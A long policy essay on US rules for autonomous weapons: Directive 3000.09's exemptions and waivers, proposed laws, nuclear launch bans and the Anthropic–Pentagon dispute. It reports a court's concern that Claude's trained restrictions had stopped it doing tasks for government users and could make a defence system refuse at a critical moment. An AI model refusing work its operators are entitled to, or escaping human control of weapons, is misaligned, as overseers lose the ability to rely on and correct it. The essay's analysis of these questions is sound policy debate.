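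There is still a good case for the exemption, because missile defences on ships are decades old and reviewing each new one would take up the time of three of the department's most senior officials. But familiar weapons can still go wrong. A Patriot battery that protects troops from ballistic missiles would probably qualify for the exemption today, and a senior official with no stake in the programme might have questioned the broad missile criteria that contributed to the loss of the British Tornado.

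### The waiver for urgent military need

A military service that wants a new weapon quickly may seek a waiver if the weapon does not qualify for an exemption. The deputy secretary of defense decides whether to grant it. The two versions of the directive differ in small but important ways.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request it | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries or the vice chairman |
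| Reason | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Legal review | Expressly protected | Not mentioned |

The 2012 text joins its three officials with "and", which suggests a joint request, whereas the current text uses "or". Breaking Defense noted that the current text lets the deputy secretary waive the review before development, the review before fielding, or both.

On a close reading, the deputy secretary still cannot waive the legal review. The waiver covers the paragraph requiring senior approval and the section listing what the senior officials must verify. It does not cover a separate section that requires the services to conduct legal reviews of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. A waiver could, however, remove the check that the review is complete before the weapon goes ahead. The 2012 directive also imposed this duty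 on the services, but its waiver clause protected the legal review by name as well. Deleting that protection therefore removed a safeguard, even if the drafters meant only to tidy the text.

By the same reasoning, the waiver does not remove the duties on testing, human judgement and the law of war. The danger is therefore that a military service fields a weapon before any senior official has confirmed that the service met those duties, when it has most reason to neglect them.

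The directive does not define what makes a need urgent, set a time limit on waivers, or require the deputy secretary to give reasons. A waiver could help a base like Tower 22 if it needed a new kind of counter-drone gun within weeks, but it could not help a crew with 15 seconds to decide.

### What Congress is told

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any waiver, and little is publicly known about how often it has used the waiver or even the ordinary review. Months after the directive changed, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Officials talked more freely about old systems. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the new directive, stressed that the department had worked with autonomous weapons "for decades" and named Aegis and Phalanx.

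The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report to the congressional defence committees, first due by 31 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved and those that have received a waiver, with dates, according to the copy of the act kept by AGORA.

A year later, Congress shortened the time allowed for reporting waivers. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the secretary of defense to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. LawAI, a group that studies law and artificial intelligence, called the provision one of the act's most important for the oversight of AI.

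The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers but gives Congress no power to veto them, and the details can be kept from the public in a classified annex. The law also covers "any successor directive", so the duty to notify would still apply if the Pentagon reissued the policy. The Pentagon could more easily avoid notifying Congress by revising the directive to exempt more weapons, because exempt weapons need no waiver and the duty to notify does not apply to them.

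### Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon's replies

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. It accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but found that the new text did not radically change the previous version.

The Pentagon agreed on that last point. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, then the official in charge of the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". He said the directive laid out requirements and did not prohibit any particular weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own account, stressed that commanders and operators must still follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

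The Pentagon's reply is accurate, and the directive's text supports it for exempt and waived weapons as well. It is a weaker answer to the concern about accountability, because the directive is an internal order that the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Its requirements last only as long as the people in charge want to keep them. The concern about accountability became more pressing in 2026.

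### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of 4 December, the department had not published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remains in force unless the department has replaced it without telling the public. In March, before the memorandum, the Congressional Research Service (2026) also gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update.

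The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These goals may conflict. A senior review can be seen as either a barrier or a means of control, and the memorandum does not specify which it is.

It defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under the 2023 directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Fixing the software the day after a mistaken strike would count as corrective action but would not meet that standard. If the revision adopted the looser definition for supervised weapons, it could weaken the requirement for a stop command without mentioning it.

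The White House memorandum also contains a waiver for contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policy. An agency may keep such a supplier for up to a year if national security requires it, and the head of the agency must report the exception in writing within 30 days. The directive sets no time limit on exceptions for weapons.

The order has caused concern in Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask what the revision would consider, because he feared the department would move too fast. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said any policy on AI could be outdated within six months. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he expects the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

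A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how the department may approve weapons without one. If officials believe the directive already guarantees a human in the loop, they may not notice when a revision moves it further from that guarantee.

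The American targeting doctrine of April 2026, under which AI would start actions while people monitor them, does not fill the gap. Doctrine guides commanders and cannot exempt a weapon from the directive. A weapon that started attacks while people monitored it would count as operator-supervised, and would need senior approval unless it qualified for an exemption. American joint doctrine has also traditionally let commanders depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it, so doctrine is a poor place for a limit meant to hold in an emergency.

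### Senator Slotkin's bill

Several members of Congress have proposed putting limits into law, where the Pentagon could not remove them alone. The most detailed waiver is in the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan. The bill would bar the Department of Defense from using AI in three ways:

- "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon"
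- to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis
- to use lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"

Only the limit on autonomous weapons could be waived. The secretary of defense could grant a waiver for up to a year at a time, but would have to do so personally and tell Congress within five days. The secretary would also have to certify that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely than trained people to produce a result its commander did not intend.

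The comparison with people is sensible and stricter than anything in the directive's waiver, but it would be hard to carry out. If trained operators make one mistake in 1,000 engagements, a tester would need about 3,000 engagements without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the weapon does no worse. The bill also requires this evidence for a waiver before formal development, when there may be no finished weapon to test.

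A weapon can also match the overall error rate of human operators while making more harmful mistakes. Suppose that over the same set of tracks, human operators make 2 false engagements and miss 8 threats, while the weapon makes 8 false engagements and misses 2 threats. Each makes ten mistakes, so the weapon passes if a missed threat counts as an unintended result. Using the earlier figures for a ship near airliners, 300 deaths for a false engagement and 40 for a missed threat, the operators' mistakes lead to 920 deaths and the weapon's to 2,480. The bill would work better if it required the weapon to match people on each kind of error separately.

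Slotkin's bill is more permissive than the directive in one respect. Its waiver would set aside the requirement for appropriate human judgement, while the deputy secretary's waiver under the directive sets aside the review but leaves that requirement in place. But the bill would reserve the waiver for a higher official, limit it to a shorter period and require faster notice to Congress.

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Sen. Slotkin's office argues that some command decisions are too risky and consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI. That argument explains why the nuclear ban has no waiver, but it is harder to reconcile with a waiver for lethal autonomous weapons, which depends on how well the machine performs.

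### The 2027 defence bill

Responsible Statecraft reported that Slotkin expected her text to go into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee mostly followed a different bill, by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

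The committee's draft would write the existing senior review into law. It would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision and intervention, to have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. A central repository would record failures and near misses, which could help correct the bias towards fatal cases discussed earlier.

The draft would also stop the military from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Slotkin's bill bans AI from the *execution* of a launch. Read literally, the committee's wording would let software carry out steps after a person had decided, while Slotkin's would not. Her wording is less clear about software that in effect makes the decision and leaves a person to carry it out. A careful law would cover both the decision and its execution. Slotkin's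 bill does not forbid AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, and neither does the committee's draft as Liang describes it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban that use in a separate bill.

The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the details to the department.

In July, three members of the House went further with the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that the bill would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This check resembles the independent second sensor discussed earlier, and would help most if the other source did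 not use the same radar data.

The House members' bill exempts missile defence systems. If the exemption covers whatever these systems target, rather than only missiles, it has a serious gap, because Patriot, a missile defence system, mistakenly killed people in aircraft in 2003. The directive has a similar weakness, since aircraft count as materiel, but it at least limits its exemption for crewed sites to defence against particular kinds of attack.

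None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November and take control on 3 January 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and military action against Iran. A memo of 3 December set out plans for a new autonomous warfare command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicated that support for it in the bill was in doubt.

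The limits on autonomous weapons may survive even if this year's bill fails. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he could reintroduce his text. The requirement to notify Congress of waivers within 30 days is already permanent law.

### The counter-drone memorandum

While Congress debated new limits, the Pentagon was trying to speed up its existing approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026, mentioned earlier, treats delay as an operational risk. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum was also meant to cut the time needed to approve tested systems for connection to the department's networks from months to days or weeks.

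Under the corrected copy of 5 November, which Vincent also described, officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the counter-drone effort. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

The memorandum puts pressure on the ordinary approvals for safety, radio frequencies and legality, and this matters more because of the exemption. A supervised gun that defends a crewed base from drone attacks does not need the senior review, so these approvals are most of the scrutiny it gets. The approvals are still required, and services must still send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office, but those reviews now go through the legal adviser of the task force whose job is to get the weapons into use.

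Hegseth has a point about delay. Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, and an official who delays a request for one adds to a risk that others bear. But recording only that risk biases officials toward approval, because one who hastily approves a faulty system has nothing to report. The department could correct this by also recording which approved systems later fired at friendly aircraft or failed in use, and who approved them.

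The memorandum is also not a reason to stretch the exemption. Many drones over bases in the United States seem to be conducting surveillance rather than attacking. A gun that automatically shot at them would not be intercepting an "attempted time-critical or saturation attack", so it would probably need the senior review. A jammer would not need that review, because the directive separately exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

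### Monitoring after approval

A weapon's approval can become outdated when the enemy changes tactics, the software is updated, or a rule that suited one sea proves dangerous in another. The 2023 directive therefore requires the services to provide for monitoring that identifies when such changes call for new tests. This requirement also applies to exempt weapons.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials who work on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarised the findings. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the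 department's principles for responsible AI.

Ten officials are too few to represent the whole department. Even if the auditors had picked the projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 7% and 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the official in charge of a weapon ought to know who will monitor it once it is in service.

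Staff shortages make improvement less likely. The office that helps teach the department about responsible AI had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought the department unlikely to fill the rest. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate committee wants to give that office more to do. A waiver is easier to defend if good monitoring follows it, since monitoring may reveal early the problems that the missed review would have caught, but these figures suggest that nobody should count on good monitoring.

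### Britain and the treaty talks

Britain has no equivalent list of exempt weapons. In its 2022 policy, it opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and accepts that the right kind of involvement varies. According to the policy, a defensive system protecting a ship from hypersonic missiles may have to open fire faster than a person could react. People would then control the system mainly by setting the limits within which it works.

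The British approach avoids some of the odd boundaries in the American directive, such as the looser terms for defending drones, but compliance is harder to check. A lawyer can say whether a target is materiel, but two reasonable officers may disagree about what is appropriate in a given context, particularly after something has gone wrong.

International rules could settle the matter for several countries at once. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The members work by consensus, so one state can block a text. Even agreement at the conference would not by itself have changed any navy's rules, because a new protocol binds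 only the states that later accept it.

The convention's rules on mines, revised in 1996, offer a useful model for an emergency exception. They require some anti-personnel mines to be inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers watch. A unit may use certain directional mines without the markings and fence for up to 72 hours, but only if the mines are right next to its own position and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out. The exception briefly replaces one precaution with another that a unit under pressure can carry out.

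### The instruments compared

| | Directive's exemption for crewed ships and bases | Directive's waiver | Slotkin's waiver (proposed) | Exception for directional mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who invokes it | The service developing the weapon | Deputy secretary of defense, on request | Secretary of defense, in person | The unit that places the mines |
| Finding needed | Supervised local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, with materiel targets only | Urgent military need | Extraordinary circumstances, and no more errors than trained people | Mines close to the unit, in an area soldiers are watching |
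| How long it lasts | As long as the use qualifies | No limit stated | One year, renewable | 72 hours |
| Who is told | No duty to tell Congress | Congress, within 30 days | Congress, within 5 days | No notice required |
| What it cannot set aside | Testing, legal review, human judgement, law of war | The same duties | Bans on AI nuclear launch and on unlawful domestic targeting | Keeping civilians out |

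The directive's waiver requires the vaguest finding and has no end date, a poor combination. An urgent need can justify fielding a weapon before three officials have reviewed it, but rarely justifies skipping the review altogether. A better waiver would postpone the review, perhaps by six months, and lapse if the officials had not approved the weapon by then. Troops would get the weapon just as quickly, and the reviewers would have evidence from its use that no test range could supply.

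## Should some restrictions have no emergency exception?

Senator Slotkin's bill allows no exceptions to its ban on using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, but it lets a senior official make exceptions to its limit on autonomous weapons. Legal and political philosophers have argued for decades about whether restrictions should have emergency exceptions, and in 2026 the question was part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers.

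### The argument for fixed rules

The argument for allowing no exception has four premises:

1. People judge worst in emergencies.
2. Enemies can exploit an exception.
3. Exceptions spread into ordinary use.
4. A firm commitment reassures other countries.

The crew of the *Vincennes* mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, which is good evidence for the first premise. But bad judgement can also stop people from firing, as it did on the *Stark*, so a fixed rule might only replace wrong shots with missed attacks. Supporters can reply that this is worthwhile when false alarms greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose an officer faces 1,000 alarms, 10 of them real, and uses the exception in 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. The officer responds to 9 attacks and fires wrongly about 50 times, so a ban is better unless missing an attack is at least 5.5 times as bad as a wrong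 shot. In the earlier illustration, a miss was 20 times as bad as shooting down one of the navy's own jets, but less than a seventh as bad as shooting down an airliner, so the ban is better near airliners but not near the jets.

The earlier example of an enemy jamming a drone over a town to make it choose its own targets illustrates the second premise. Enemies can exploit fixed rules too. Fighters who know that a weapon will never fire near a hospital can park a launcher beside one. The force using the weapon then loses a shot and perhaps some of its own soldiers, whereas an enemy who exploits an exception makes the force kill people it meant to spare.

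The Pentagon's exemption for supervised weapons grew in 2023, which supports the third premise, though officials may have widened it deliberately and for good reasons. The 72-hour exception for directional mines has kept the same wording since 1996. A 72-hour limit is easy to check, while the term "time-critical" in the Pentagon's exemption is open to interpretation. The premise is therefore most convincing for vague exceptions.

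The fourth premise matters most for nuclear weapons. France, Britain, China and the United States have all said they would require a person's involvement in any decision to use them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. Rivals cannot check whether a state is keeping this promise, because engineers can change software overnight and no state will open its command system to inspectors. Still, a government cannot abandon a public law as quietly as an internal order. A promise with an emergency exception would not reassure rivals, because they worry about what a state would do in an emergency.

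### The argument for discretion

People who favour discretion usually argue first that some attacks arrive before a person can decide how to respond. A commander would have no time to exercise discretion during such an attack either. They reply that the commander exercises it earlier, by choosing when to turn the automatic mode on and for how long, and that a flat ban would remove this choice. This is a good argument for having an exception, but not for leaving its terms open.

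Supporters of emergency exceptions add that nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, as Israel's navy found when an unexpected missile hit the *Hanit*. However, nobody has tested the weapon for unforeseen cases either, so its software is probably least reliable there. A person can at least notice that something is odd. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to give a commander the freedom to depart from a rule than to give it to a machine.

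Failing to fire at a real threat may also be catastrophic. If that failure would lead to a million deaths and a wrong shot would lead to 300, the threshold formula allows firing when the probability that the threat is real is 0.03%. Opponents object that stakes this high would justify firing at almost anything, and that a wrong shot can also be catastrophic if it starts a war. Supporters can accept both points and still insist that the size of the danger matters, provided that the calculation credits the shot only with the harm it would prevent and includes all the harm it might cause.

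Finally, supporters of discretion want an accountable commander to decide, since a court martial can try an officer but not a program. In practice this accountability is often weak. The Pentagon, for example, disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. But accountability is no stronger under fixed rules, because the person who wrote an order to hold fire may have left the post years before a crew dies obeying it.

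### Schauer on rules and exceptions

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (1991) that the line between a rule and its exceptions often depends on wording. "No vehicles in the park, except ambulances" forbids the same things as "no vehicles other than ambulances in the park". Likewise, a ban on automatic fire with an exception for firing at missiles is the same as a ban on automatic fire at everything except missiles. Such an exception makes the rule more detailed, whereas a power to set the rule aside whenever it seems to give a bad result makes it less binding.

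Schauer explained why anyone would want binding rules in *Playing by the Rules*, published the same year. A rule that requires a person's approval to fire might exist to protect airliners, but it will sometimes block a shot when no airliner is within 200 km. If the crew may ignore the rule whenever they think its purpose does not apply, they are deciding from scratch and can make all the errors the rule was supposed to prevent. Schauer still allowed especially strong reasons to override a rule.

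Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, saw a gap in any such defence of rules. A rule-maker can have good reason to want everyone to follow a rule every time, while someone who is sure it is wrong in a particular case has good reason to break it. A captain who sees a missile coming, for example, will not care that the rule gives better results on average.

Building a limit into software removes the temptation to break it, except for whoever holds the override. A fixed rule in software is also stricter than the same rule in a manual, because a captain can disobey the manual and answer for it later but cannot bypass a firing circuit that has no override.

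### Walzer on supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer wrote the best-known account of when an emergency may override even the ban on deliberately killing civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he borrowed the term "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and set two conditions. The danger must be imminent, and it must be unusual and horrifying, such as conquest by Nazi Germany. Imminence alone is not enough, since soldiers face imminent danger in every battle.

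Walzer thought that Britain's bombing of German cities met these conditions early in the war, when the country stood alone and had no other effective way to strike back, but not once victory was in sight. Most of the civilians died in those later years. He also thought that leaders who break the ban in a true supreme emergency still do wrong and must bear the guilt.

By this standard, an attack on a frigate or an outpost is not a supreme emergency, so the troops defending it could not use Walzer's argument to set aside the protection of civilians. They would not need the argument to switch a gun to automatic mode against missiles, because shooting down a missile wrongs nobody.

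The Australian philosopher Tony Coady objected that the doctrine favours states over other threatened groups, and that leaders will claim a supreme emergency when they do not face one. He preferred to allow no exemption. Other critics think the threshold is arbitrary, because a disaster just short of it would not justify an exemption. The British bombing supports Coady's fear of misuse, since the policy outlasted the emergency by years. Walzer can fairly answer that Britain violated his conditions, but an exception for a weapon needs conditions that people will follow under pressure.

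### Nuclear locks and advance delegation

Planners of nuclear command want a weapon always to work when the president orders its use and never to work otherwise. Measures that make unauthorised use harder tend to make authorised use less certain, a conflict the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. In 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. Some commanders feared that the codes would not reach them in a war, and the Navy's missile submarines went without comparable locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force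 had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force has denied. If Blair was right, people who distrusted a fixed restriction had quietly bypassed it at all times, not just in emergencies.

Presidents also delegated authority in advance. In 1957, Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned in January 1961 that a commander who faced a Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. If an attack killed the president or cut him off, standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional. Lyndon Johnson changed those instructions in October 1968. Advance delegation meant that deterrence did not depend on the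 president's survival, but it also let an excessively broad order stay in force until somebody reviewed it.

These orders passed authority from one person to another, while the Soviet Union came closer to passing it to a machine. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliation and rejected it. They built a system called Perimeter instead, in which a few officers in a bunker could launch only if leaders had switched the system on, sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leaders had failed.

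### Why the proposed nuclear ban has no exception

Liang notes that in 2023 members of both parties sought a flat ban on launches by AI. The Pentagon says it already follows such a policy. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that no policy "to put this decision in the hands of AI" was under consideration.

There are good reasons to omit an emergency exception. Nobody can recall an American ballistic missile after launch, so a stop command would be useless. Nobody can test the software against real examples of the nuclear attacks it would need to recognise, because none have occurred. And the ban still lets a president delegate the decision to another person, which meets most of the need for an exception.

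The main reason, however, is that launching at once prevents little. It does not stop the warheads already on their way, and a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours later. Suppose that a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people, while launching immediately in a real attack would save 1 million more than waiting. Launching immediately would then save lives on balance only if the probability of a real attack were above 100/101, or about 99%. If only 1 alarm in 1,000 is a real attack, the warning would have to be about 100,000 times as likely during an attack as without one to reach that threshold. In 1979, an American warning centre's computers displayed a large Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise, so it is hard to believe that any single system could meet that standard.

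In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested an automated nuclear response system to keep deterrence credible, because they feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. Their concern is more serious for a country whose few weapons could all be lost in one strike. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, though "automatic" may mean orders given in advance to officers. For the United States, it is safer to rely on submarines and delegate launch authority to people than to automate the response.

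A ban on letting AI start a launch also leaves much of the danger in place. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, asked in the Washington Post report how much AI would influence the human decision. If a president has six minutes to decide and software rates an attack as almost certainly real, the president is formally in control but may have little basis for disagreeing.

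### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used the Claude AI models, made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

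Anthropic's main argument on weapons was about reliability. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the company also said in court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Unlike the objection about reliability, this one would not necessarily disappear if the models improved.

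Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, seemed more interested in autonomous weapons. The Republic reported that he had come to consider Anthropic's restrictions an irrational obstacle as the military gives more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles.

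Whatever the department intended, "all lawful uses" would cover autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban them and the Pentagon's directive allows them after review. A supplier that accepts this wording has to rely on a directive the Pentagon can rewrite.

### The missile-attack hypothetical

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack.

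In the Washington Post's account, the conversation took place in January, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and a defence official summarised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called this "patently false" in both accounts and said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

The articles may describe two conversations, or one that people remember differently. Neither cites a recording, and the two sides' draft contracts would be better evidence than either side's memory. If Amodei gave that answer, it was a bad one, because an exception that depends on reaching a company by telephone could easily come too late. But the hypothetical doesn't show that the two sides disagreed about missile defence, because on Anthropic's account it had already offered the exception, and on 24 February Amodei repeated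 in a meeting with Defense Secretary Hegseth that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This is a fair objection to exceptions that an outsider has to approve in the middle of a battle. It is less convincing as an objection to exceptions in general, since the Pentagon's own directive exempts several classes of weapon.

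### The government's measures and the courts

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. He refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

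In June, the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the directive's revision. National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

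The scope of "knowledge and approval" is unclear. If the phrase applies to the whole list, a supplier could keep a limit the government had accepted in the contract. If it applies only to modifying a system, even an agreed limit might violate the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do.

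Two courts then ruled differently. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic had no back door into the deployed models. The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. It concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic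 Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling covers defence work, not the whole government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

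### May a supplier refuse the exception?

Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons need an emergency exception. A person can believe that ships should have automatic missile defence and still think that a software company is entitled to decline to build it, or oppose all autonomous weapons and think that Congress, not a company, should ban them.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* opposes a supplier's veto, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. The argument for letting suppliers refuse is that they may know best how their products fail, and that the buyer can still go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

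Much depends on where the supplier puts its limit.

| Limit | Effect in an emergency |
|---|---|
| A clause in the contract | The software still works, and an officer can break the contract and argue about it later |
| Training that makes the model refuse | The model may refuse at the critical moment, and a telephone call cannot quickly retrain it |
| A remote switch | The supplier can stop the system, or leave it running, during the attack |

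The California court found that Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing its limits on military use. The D.C. Circuit worried about limits trained into the model itself. Both can be right, because a company without access to the deployed model could still train a later version to refuse. The Pentagon could test a new version before installing it and keep the old one if necessary, but testers could easily miss refusals that occur only in rare situations.

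If a supplier refuses before the Pentagon builds its software into a weapon, the buyer loses time and money, but a supplier that can refuse during an attack can stop the weapon without any responsibility for the ship. NSPM-11 is right to rule out such a hidden power, but doing so does not require treating a company as a security risk for openly stating its limits before signing.

### A missile salvo against a ship

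If four missiles cross the horizon together and will hit a ship in 20 seconds, a person who needs 15 seconds per decision can approve only one shot. In this case, the need for speed justifies letting the system fire without a person approving each shot.

As Schauer's argument suggests, people who favour fixed rules can accept this by writing a more detailed rule that allows automatic fire only at missiles. They would still face a hard choice if a missile approached from behind a friendly ship. Firing through the blocked arc might hit a few sailors on that ship (friendly fire hit the *Missouri* but killed no one), while holding fire might kill many more on the defending ship. No commander could weigh this in 20 seconds, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the block on that arc has an exception.

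### Soldiers cut off by jamming

In the second case, 30 soldiers are about to be overrun. They have an armed robot, but its operator is 20 km away and the enemy has jammed the link. Should the robot start choosing its own targets?

The attackers are 300 metres away and advancing at 3 metres per second, so they will arrive in 100 seconds. If a person needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, there is time to approve 20 shots. The soldiers have lost communications but still have time to decide, so an exception could let a soldier on the spot approve shots in place of the distant operator, using a cable that the enemy cannot jam. This resembles Eisenhower's delegation, with much less at stake.

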